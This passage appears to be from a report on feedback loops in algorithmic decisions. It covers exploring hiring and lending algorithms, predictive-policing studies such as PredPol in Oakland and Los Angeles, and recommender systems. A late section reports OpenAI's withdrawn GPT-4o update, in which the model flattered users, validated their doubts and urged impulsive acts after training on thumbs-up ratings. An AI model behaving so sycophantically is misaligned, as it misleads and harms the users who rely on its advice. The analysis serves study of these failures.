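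Where the bonus made no difference, the greedy learner may already have been seeing enough variety. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) cites theoretical work in which greedy learners do well without deliberate exploration if the people they assess are diverse enough. Jiang and colleagues also mention a study of spam filtering in which a greedy filter did better than one that randomly let through some suspected spam. A learner that never explores can stay wrong, but it does not always.

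The figures probably overstate how well the exploring methods perform. The researchers tuned each of them in hindsight and reported the best setting, which a working lender could not do, while the greedy learner had nothing to tune. They also calculated the loss by treating the decisions of a model fitted to the whole dataset as correct. Only two of the datasets concern credit, and together they hold fewer than 1,700 cases.

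### A firm that interviews one applicant in twenty

Li and colleagues used the records of a large American company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters saw only what applicants had entered on a website, and rejected about 95% of applicants without an interview. About 10% of the interviews led to a hire, meaning the company made an offer and the candidate accepted.

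The researchers built two algorithms for choosing whom to interview and trained both on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The first, which they call supervised learning, predicts each applicant's chance of being hired and picks those with the highest chance. The second, an exploring algorithm, starts from the same prediction but adds 1.96 times its uncertainty, a measure of how unusual the applicant's features are in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and another has a predicted chance of 10% and an uncertainty of 8 points. The first applicant scores 23.9% and the second 25.7%, so the exploring algorithm picks the applicant with the lower prediction.

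Both algorithms then worked through the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019 in batches of 100, and could award as many interviews as the recruiters could. After each batch, the researchers added the new results to the training data. The supervised algorithm therefore learned from the applicants it picked, though it never chose them to gain information.

| | Recruiters | Supervised algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
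|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those picked | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those picked | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants in this period. Their share of the supervised algorithm's picks was about a third of that, and their share of the exploring algorithm's picks was nearly twice that. The exploring algorithm was not designed to increase diversity. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because the groups were small and partly because these applicants' other features were less common.

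### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The demographic figures are simple counts, because the firm knew the background of most applicants. The hiring rates are harder to establish, because the algorithms picked many people whom the recruiters had rejected. Li and colleagues estimated these rates in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at people the firm had interviewed, and used a separate model to estimate which of them the recruiters had favoured most. Where this ranking disagreed with the supervised algorithm's, the firm had hired 17% to 20% of the people the algorithm preferred and 5% to 8% of those the recruiters preferred. The exploring algorithm did about as well as the supervised one. This comparison may be unfair to the recruiters, though, because their main contribution could have been screening out weak applicants before the interview stage.

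The second approach, *inverse propensity weighting*, uses each interviewed person to represent similar people whom the recruiters turned down. Suppose an algorithm picks 100 applicants. Recruiters interview 10% of applicants like the first 80 and 50% of applicants like the other 20, so the records contain results for eight people from the first group and ten from the second. If the firm hired four of the eight and one of the ten, the plain hiring rate is 5 out of 18, or 28%. But each person interviewed from the first group represents ten applicants and each from the second represents two, so the weighted estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 2)/100, or 42%. The rates of 32% and 27% in the table come from this method.

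Weighting works only if the recruiters used no information that is missing from the data. If they had spotted the four good candidates from something in their files that the researchers did not record, the other 72 people of that type would be worse and the estimate would be too high. Li and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw nearly the same information as the researchers. But the data leave out some details, such as the exact university.

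The third approach tests this assumption. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of generosity passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the people who got past the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did no better and if anything slightly worse. The random assignment also identifies borderline candidates, who got an interview only because their recruiter was generous. Among these, people with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired. Those with high scores from the exploring algorithm were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high scores from the supervised algorithm were less likely to be.

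This is the study's strongest evidence, but it applies only to applicants whom at least some recruiters would have interviewed.

### Did the supervised algorithm make worse decisions?

The study's hiring rates do not show that learning only from approvals led to worse choices than a fully informed firm would make. The supervised algorithm's estimated hiring rate was five percentage points higher than the exploring algorithm's, but the two were almost identical by the end of the period, and their estimates over time were too noisy to tell apart.

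The results suggest that the supervised algorithm passed over many Black and Hispanic applicants who would have done about as well as the people it picked. If those applicants had been much weaker, another algorithm that gave Black and Hispanic applicants almost six times as large a share of its interviews should have had a far lower hiring rate. This evidence of wrong refusals is indirect and depends on the weighting.

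The researchers also saw no sign that either algorithm learned much during the 16 months. One reason is that they could add a result to the training data only if the recruiters had interviewed the person too. In their illustration, the exploring algorithm selects 50 theatre graduates for interview, but the recruiters interviewed only five of them. With only five results to learn from, its estimates stay uncertain and it keeps giving theatre graduates a large bonus. In live use the bonuses would have shrunk faster, so the 24.3% might have been lower.

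To test how the algorithms might learn, Li and colleagues changed the data so that one group's hiring rate rose during 2018 until every member would be hired. When the group was Black applicants, the exploring algorithm soon selected almost nobody else for interviews. The supervised algorithm took much longer to respond because it rarely interviewed anyone from the group. When a group's hiring rate was made to fall instead, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number of its members it selected. Exploration gives a group's members a chance to show that they would be hired, but does not guarantee the group a share of the interviews.

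Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality. If managers undervalue a group in interviews, an algorithm that learns from their decisions will undervalue it too, however much it explores. Job performance would be a better measure, but the firm had ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people in the training data. In that small and unrepresentative sample, the algorithms' scores tended to rise with performance, while the recruiters' preferences did not.

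### Who bears the cost of exploring

A failed exploratory interview uses some of a firm's staff time. By the estimates above, the exploring algorithm would have led to about 50 more unsuccessful interviews per thousand than the supervised one. An exploratory loan can do more harm, because a borrower who defaults may have trouble getting credit afterwards. Wei notes that a lender could include this harm when deciding how much to weigh a default against a successful loan.

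The method in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) caps the share of approvals that turn out to be wrong. In every round, it separates applicants of familiar types, for whom the lender has enough results, from everyone else. It uses a trained model to decide on the familiar applicants under a stricter cap, then approves some of the others within the remaining allowance for wrong approvals.

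Suppose a lender caps its overall default rate at 15% and holds familiar applicants to 10%. If it approves 900 familiar applicants, at most about 90 default. It can then approve 52 unfamiliar applicants and stay within the cap even if all of them default, because 142 defaults out of 952 is 14.9%. If it knew that only 30% of them would default, it could approve 300, but it is still trying to learn that rate. Guaranteeing the cap in every round therefore slows learning.

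Keswani and colleagues prove that their method stays within the cap and that its decisions approach those of the best policy the cap allows. The proof assumes that the lender's original policy already met the cap. In tests on the Adult and German Credit data, they report that results improved for all groups as data accumulated, with only a small loss in overall performance. Lenders can also choose an exploration strategy that takes group fairness into account.

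The cap protects the lender more directly than it protects borrowers. It limits the total number of bad loans, but the exploratory loans all go to applicants of types with few past approvals. They may already have had little access to credit, so a default could hurt them most. Without exploration, though, the same types would continue to get no loans.

Exploration may also be unfair to individuals. In the hiring example above, the applicant with a predicted chance of 20% lost an interview to someone with a predicted chance of 10%, because the firm would learn more from the second person. If race contributes to the bonus, the practice may conflict with laws against treating people differently by race.

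Li and colleagues also tested a version of the exploring algorithm without access to race, ethnicity or gender. The share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hiring rate dropped slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. When race was included, Asian applicants had received smaller bonuses because their race was very common among applicants. Without it, their less common educational and work histories made them look more unusual.

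A quota did worse in this setting. When the researchers made the supervised algorithm's selections match the make-up of the applicant pool, the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They think this happened because the rule applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the algorithm had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none. A quota over a longer period might have reduced the hiring rate less.

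### When applicants adapt to the rule

All of these methods assume that an applicant's file is accurate. Applicants have reasons to improve their files, for example by timing credit card payments to raise a credit score or hiding keywords in white text on a résumé. One-sided feedback makes this harder to detect, because a lender sees results only for people who met its standard, including those who adjusted their files to meet it.

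In the model by Harris and colleagues, each applicant can change their features by a limited amount and makes the smallest change that secures approval. Suppose a lender wants borrowers with a true credit score of at least 600 and knows that people can add up to 30 points. It can require a score of 630, which only people with a true score of at least 600 can reach. An approved applicant with exactly 630 may have started anywhere from 600 to 630. An applicant with 650 had no need to change anything, so 650 is their true score.

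The proposed algorithm raises the approval threshold in this way and learns only from files that are certain to be unaltered. Its average shortfall against the best fixed rule for honest applicants shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of applicants. But the bound on this shortfall also contains a factor of roughly (1 − δ)^(−d), where d is the number of features and δ is how far applicants can shift their features on a scale that puts every applicant at distance 1 from the centre. At δ = 0.1, this factor is about 3 for 10 features and 190 for 50, so the guarantee may be of little use to a lender with detailed files and few applicants.

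The method also gets no direct evidence from people near the bar, whose cases are the hardest to decide. It has to infer their prospects from the results of stronger applicants. This works in the model because the population is varied and an applicant's value is a weighted sum of features plus noise.

A second algorithm approves everyone at first, so nobody gains anything by altering a file at that stage. The guaranteed limit on its shortfall grows much more slowly with the number of features, but its average shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). Keswani and colleagues reject this kind of strategy as unrealistic because a bank would have to accept heavy losses at the start. Harris and colleagues give proofs but no data from real applicants. Applicants who learned of a bonus for unusual features might also alter their files to look unusual.

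### What only random assignment could show

Li and colleagues say that the ideal study would randomly assign applicants to recruiters, a supervised algorithm or an exploring algorithm. The firm's records cannot replace such a trial because they contain no results for people who had no chance of an interview, and an algorithm tested on past decisions cannot collect the data it would have collected in use. The researchers found no reports of firms using exploring algorithms to hire.

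The closest field evidence they cite concerns policies, not algorithms. Miller (2017) found that temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation, and Whatley (1990) found a similar pattern among firms that began to hire Black workers around the First World War. The gains would be expected to last if employers had corrected a mistaken belief, but they could also have lasted for other reasons, such as new employees recommending people they know.

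The firm could have answered some of these questions by assigning a small share of its interviews at random. It held 2,275 interviews in 2018 and 2019, and could have given 200 of them to people drawn at random from those the exploring algorithm picked and the recruiters rejected. If 27% of those people had been hired, the margin of error would have been about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish 27% from the recruiters' 10%, without any assumption about what the recruiters had noticed. Kilbertus and colleagues reached a related conclusion for lending, where a policy that gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval produces the data needed to find the best policy.

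A trial at one firm would still not show the effects of wider adoption. Part of the benefit of exploring comes from finding good candidates whom other employers overlook. Li and colleagues point out that if all firms used similar algorithms, they would compete for the same people, and each would gain less.

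## Policing, recommendation and chat assistants in use

Officers who patrol one district do not see what happens in another, so a police department gets the same one-sided feedback as a lender. But a lender's bad loans count against further approvals, while a police department's mistakes can reinforce themselves. The favoured outcome is a recorded crime in a place officers already patrol, and each record becomes a reason to send another patrol there, even if officers would have found just as much crime elsewhere.

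PredPol was for years the most widely used software for deciding where to patrol. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet across and rates each one. The rating starts from a background crime rate and rises with each recent recorded crime, though this increase fades over time. Officers receive a map of the highest-rated boxes and patrol them, and the crimes recorded there feed into later ratings. Residents report some of these crimes and officers discover others, but only the discoveries depend directly on where officers patrol.

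### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived. They based the estimate on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Two areas, West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

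They then applied PredPol's published algorithm to the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. This result shows only that the algorithm reproduced a skew already in the data. It involves no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records.

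In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added a feedback loop. They raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and used the extra crimes in later predictions. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% increase was an assumption, so the simulation doesn't establish whether patrols actually find extra crime.

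According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac answer that they chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent comparison. They argue that any police data will over-represent places where officers or residents document crime more thoroughly. That is a good reason to expect data on other crimes to be skewed too. The feedback loop should be weaker for burglary or car theft, though, since victims report many of those crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby.

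### Drawing patrols from an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model the loop as draws of coloured balls from an urn. A department has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

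Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with three balls for district A and one for the other. A's share of the patrols settles at a random level that averages 75% and ends above half in 87.5% of runs. The police never learn from further patrols that the districts are alike, because each district's record grows in proportion to the patrols it receives. If the starting record is long, the share barely moves. For example, if the urn starts with 609 balls for one district and 379 for the other, the first district's share stays within a few percentage points of 62%.

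In the urn model, when crime rates differ, the share of patrols sent to the district with more crime tends to 100%. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a patrol that finds crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. By their standard, patrols should match each district's share of crime, so B should get about 52% of them.

Whether this is an error depends on the department's objective. The delivery robot was right to settle on the better route, and a department that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible would be right to send every patrol to B. Doing so would be wrong if the department also wanted to protect people in A, or to know how much crime there is.

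The theorem also does not specify how long the drift takes. If the urn follows its average path, A's record grows in proportion to B's record raised to the power 10/11. From an even start, B's record would have to grow to about 31 billion times its initial size before B's share reached 90%. So when two districts have similar crime rates, the practical danger is that the starting skew never goes away.

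Limited memory makes the drift faster because new discoveries then count for more. PredPol gives recent crimes more weight. Ensign and colleagues imitate this by removing each ball with a 1% chance per day. They simulated the two Oakland districts with the most drug records, which had 609 and 379 records and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the busier district. Calculated along the average path, its share would rise from 62% to about 94% in that time with limited memory, and to about 70% without it. The paper reports similar results without limited memory, but this calculation suggests much slower drift.

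The table shows the busiest district's eventual share of patrols when it is paired first with the second-busiest district and then with a quiet one that has seven records and an estimated 2.36 incidents a day. The third row comes from solving the paper's equation for the Oakland figures.

| Records in the urn | Against the second-busiest district | Against a quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Starting records | 62% | 99% |
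| Officers' discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Discoveries and residents' reports, equally weighted | 60% | 66% |
| Share that matches estimated drug use | 57% | 61% |

Residents' reports weaken the loop considerably, because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer is, and the remaining error is three to five percentage points. But the calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the same rate. If residents report 60% of crimes in one district and 30% in the other, the first will appear twice as dangerous even when the two are equally dangerous. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. Districts where fewer victims reported crimes received fewer predicted hotspots than their true crime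 rates justified.

### Discounting discoveries by the chance of a patrol

Ensign and colleagues' correction filters the data going into the prediction software without changing the software itself. If the department patrols district A 90% of the time, it discards 90% of the records of crimes officers discover there. If it patrols district B 10% of the time, it discards 10% of the records from there. When the two districts have equal crime rates, each contributes 9% of the records that full-time patrols would produce (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B), so the uneven patrols no longer skew the data.

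In the urn simulations, the corrected patrols appeared to converge on the shares in the last row of the table. The researchers also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol itself, training it on the previous 180 days of records. Without the correction, the results varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right shares. The corrected results were still noisy, but they fluctuated around those shares.

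Discarding data slows learning. At a 90–10 split between equal districts, the department keeps 18% of its discoveries, and at 99–1 it keeps about 2%. It could instead keep every discovery and apply the inverse propensity weighting from the hiring study, but a few heavily weighted records can then dominate the estimate. At the 90–10 split, a crime found in B would count nine times as much as one found in A.

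Both versions need every district to have some chance of a patrol. Ensign and colleagues chose the simulated patrols at random, in proportion to predicted crime. In practice, PredPol gives officers a fixed number of top-rated boxes. A box that never makes the list produces no discoveries, and reweighting cannot correct for their absence. The department would have to deliberately send some patrols to other boxes and log where its officers actually went. The correction also does not fix uneven reporting by residents, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if discoveries and reports do not follow the true crime rate.

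### What happened when officers used the software

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the best-known field trial and found no sign of racial bias in arrests. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes chosen by either an algorithm or a human crime analyst. The method was picked at random each day, and the officers did not know which it was.

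The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it did not, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the boxes it chose had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

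Because days were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the algorithm's maps did not immediately change who was arrested, compared with the analysts' maps. It is weak evidence about a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same places, so any skew that built up in the crime records could have affected both. The analysts' maps may also have been biased, which the trial could not test. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using crimes reported to the police rather than arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. Two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

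Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, examined the feedback loop more directly by measuring how patrols affected later crime records. On November 20, 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used. The software kept calculating the old set of patrol boxes but stopped sending them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol before the change with similar boxes that they were not told about afterwards.

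The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, or about three in every 42 district shifts, since each police district had 24 boxes per shift. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. The direction of the feedback loop therefore depends on the type of crime, because deterring burglary shrinks the record and makes the software less likely to send officers back, whereas finding traffic offences adds to the record.

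The software in this jurisdiction did not use traffic offences, so traffic arrests could not feed back into its predictions and complete the upward loop. Deterrence can mislead a department in the other direction, because a box that is quiet only while officers are present may look safe enough to leave. Jabri also found that the patrols had unequal effects by race. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, with no matching fall for Black people, and Jabri found suggestive evidence of more traffic arrests of Black people. The working paper covers one unnamed jurisdiction, and its design provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but its data come from a system in ordinary use.

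The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined real predictions from PredPol and found that the fewer white residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict a crime there. The Markup could not establish how long officers spent in the predicted places, so its analysis does not cover the part of the loop in which patrols produce new records.

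There is also little evidence that the software prevents crime. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, an overview by the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes a randomised evaluation of a different prediction model in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime. It also cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met its strongest standard of evidence. An analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. This suggests that the predictions did not reliably fulfil themselves, although the analysis provides little evidence about crimes that officers discovered on their own.

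### Comparing the software with what it replaces

Police departments sent patrols to crime hotspots long before they bought prediction software, and this older practice can create the same loop. In a simulation based on Baltimore's crime records, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with two simpler methods of mapping hotspots from past crimes, one using a month of data and the other a year.

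The simulation ran for 300 days in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and whether residents' reports were included. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers detected 75% of crimes and three detected 87.5%. When residents' reports were included, they covered 40% of crimes. Detected and reported crimes then determined where the next day's patrols went.

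PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in most settings it also had the smallest racial gap in patrols. But its patrols became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods over time in all eight. The same happened in six settings with the one-month method and in three with the one-year method. A department that tested PredPol for a few weeks could therefore reasonably prefer it and later end up with the more skewed system.

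Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the software used only aggravated assaults, but in most settings they shifted towards white neighbourhoods when it used all crimes. Racial bias in these systems therefore does not always run in the direction that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

The simulation treats Baltimore's crime records as a complete list of the city's crimes. This hides the problem Lum and Isaac identified, because a neighbourhood that officers had watched too closely would count as having more crime. The simulation also assumes that patrols do not deter anyone, contrary to what Jabri found. It gives better evidence about how the methods drift from a given starting point than about which neighbourhoods Baltimore over-polices.

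A feedback loop can form even without bias in the original data. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues report that hotspots emerged in their simulations even when the crime data were completely random, and they attribute this to the choice of model. Semsar and colleagues object that only the ten top-ranked regions could receive patrols, so a shortage of officers might have produced the hotspots regardless of the model. They also point out that no hotspots formed when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback from the random-data simulation. The combination of random differences, scarce patrols and feedback seems to have been enough to produce hotspots.

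### When a system recommends what people already clicked

A system that recommends articles, videos or search terms can create a similar loop. The favoured outcome is a click on an item the system has shown. Clicks raise the item's rank, so the system shows it more often and it gets more clicks. An item that nobody sees gets no clicks, even if people would have liked it.

If the system shows items in proportion to their past clicks, the urn model applies directly. When two equally appealing articles each start with one click, one of them ends up with more than 90% of all showings in one run out of five.

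A recommender has an advantage over a police department because it can log every showing and divide clicks by showings. An article with 30 clicks from 300 showings then ranks equally with one that has a single click from ten. This removes the advantage of being shown more often, but a good article can still do badly by chance. If readers click an article 10% of the time, it has a 35% chance of getting no clicks in its first ten showings. A system that then drops it collects no more data that could correct the mistake. Exploration does little harm in this setting, since showing someone a dull article is far less serious than a loan default or a missed burglary.

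The problem includes losing users as well as dropping items. In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, many users from one group left, but the average interest of those who remained would have looked healthy. To detect this loss, a platform would need to track everyone who joined, including those who left, rather than only its current users.

Lum and Isaac give the example of Google Flu Trends, a deployed system that estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches. It over-predicted flu cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people attribute this to a change in Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. The system then counted the extra searches as signs of illness. This is an after-the-fact explanation rather than the result of a controlled test. It also doesn't describe a full loop, because nothing in the account indicates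 that the flu estimates changed the suggestions in turn. But it shows how one part of a system can contaminate the data that another part uses as independent evidence.

Clicks may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose 12% of readers click a sensational headline and a quarter of them are glad they did, while 8% click a plainer one and three quarters of them are glad. The first article gets more clicks, but it satisfies only 3% of the people who see its headline, compared with 6% for the second. The platform would need a different reward, such as readers' own ratings of articles. To test how much this matters, it could randomly assign some users to a ranking based on clicks and others to one based on ratings, then ask both groups the same questions about what they saw.

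Ratings are incomplete too, because only people who saw an article can rate it. They may also reward whatever pleases readers at the time, a problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

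In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

For ChatGPT, the favoured outcome is an answer that the user likes on first reading. Some users rate its answers, OpenAI turns the ratings into a reward, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The reward leaves out what happens later, such as whether the user regrets taking the advice, and the opinions of users who don't rate answers.

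OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's total reward is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer gets the higher reward once w exceeds one third.

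The same example shows why testing each change separately might not help. If each of two changes effectively gives approval a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still wins with either change alone. Together they give approval a weight of 0.4, and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI similarly reports that each change in the update, which also included changes to memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial by itself.

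This evidence comes from a live system, and OpenAI, which trained the model, knows its reward signals better than any outsider. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. A controlled test would train copies of the same model with and without the ratings and compare how often each one flatters users. OpenAI also rolled the model back within days, so the episode may show the effect of one round of training on approval, but not how far repeated rounds would have gone.

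### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI checked the model in several ways before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and company researchers were studying related behaviour.

The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their responses with other users'. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on such measures, so the good result offered little reassurance.

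The A/B test is still useful evidence that a reward based on users' immediate approval can diverge from what benefits them in the long run, even without unusual prompts or hostile users. OpenAI published no figures from the test, but users on average appear to have favoured a model that the company judged harmful enough to withdraw a few days later.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good metrics and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

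The company then announced several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

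The first statement added that the company would revise how it uses feedback, to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This addresses the cause more directly than extra tests do, but it is harder to carry out because a rating arrives within seconds, while the result of advice about a job or a marriage may take months to appear and may have many other causes. Both statements describe plans, so neither shows whether the changes worked.

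### Documentation and monitoring

Lambert and colleagues propose *Reward Reports*, documents in which designers record what a learning system optimises, why they chose that objective and what side effects they expect. Designers update the report after release, as they change the system or learn how it behaves. A model's accuracy at launch is a poor guide to a system that changes the data it later learns from, so a report written once would soon be out of date.

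In a Reward Report for the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have listed the new reward signal and considered what might go wrong if its influence grew. OpenAI admits that it said too little in its release notes about what it had changed. Still, a report might not have prevented the release. The company already knew that sycophancy was a risk, but it lacked a test for it and a rule for acting on testers' doubts. Lambert and colleagues argue for Reward Reports on general grounds and do not test whether teams that write them make fewer mistakes.

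Monitoring after release was more clearly successful, since OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the rollout. Conditions were favourable because the change was sudden, hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, and the previous version was ready to restore. A patrol system that drifts over several years shows no such sudden change, and the crimes that officers miss do not lead to complaints about the software.

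Two outside audits of policing systems helped to end or discredit them, but neither repaired a feedback loop in a system that stayed in use. According to the R Street Institute, the Los Angeles police department's inspector general had too little data to tell whether PredPol had reduced crime, and the department stopped using it in 2020. In 2019, Chicago ended a system that scored individual people, after the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores and poor controls.

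Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities simulate a policing system on local data before they adopt it. This could reveal which neighbourhoods a method tends to favour, but a simulation that treats police records as accurate would miss any skew already in them. A city could get better evidence by sending a small, random share of its patrols to places the software did not choose and logging the time officers spent there. Such logging is practical, since officers in the Los Angeles trial used their car computers to record when they entered and left each box.
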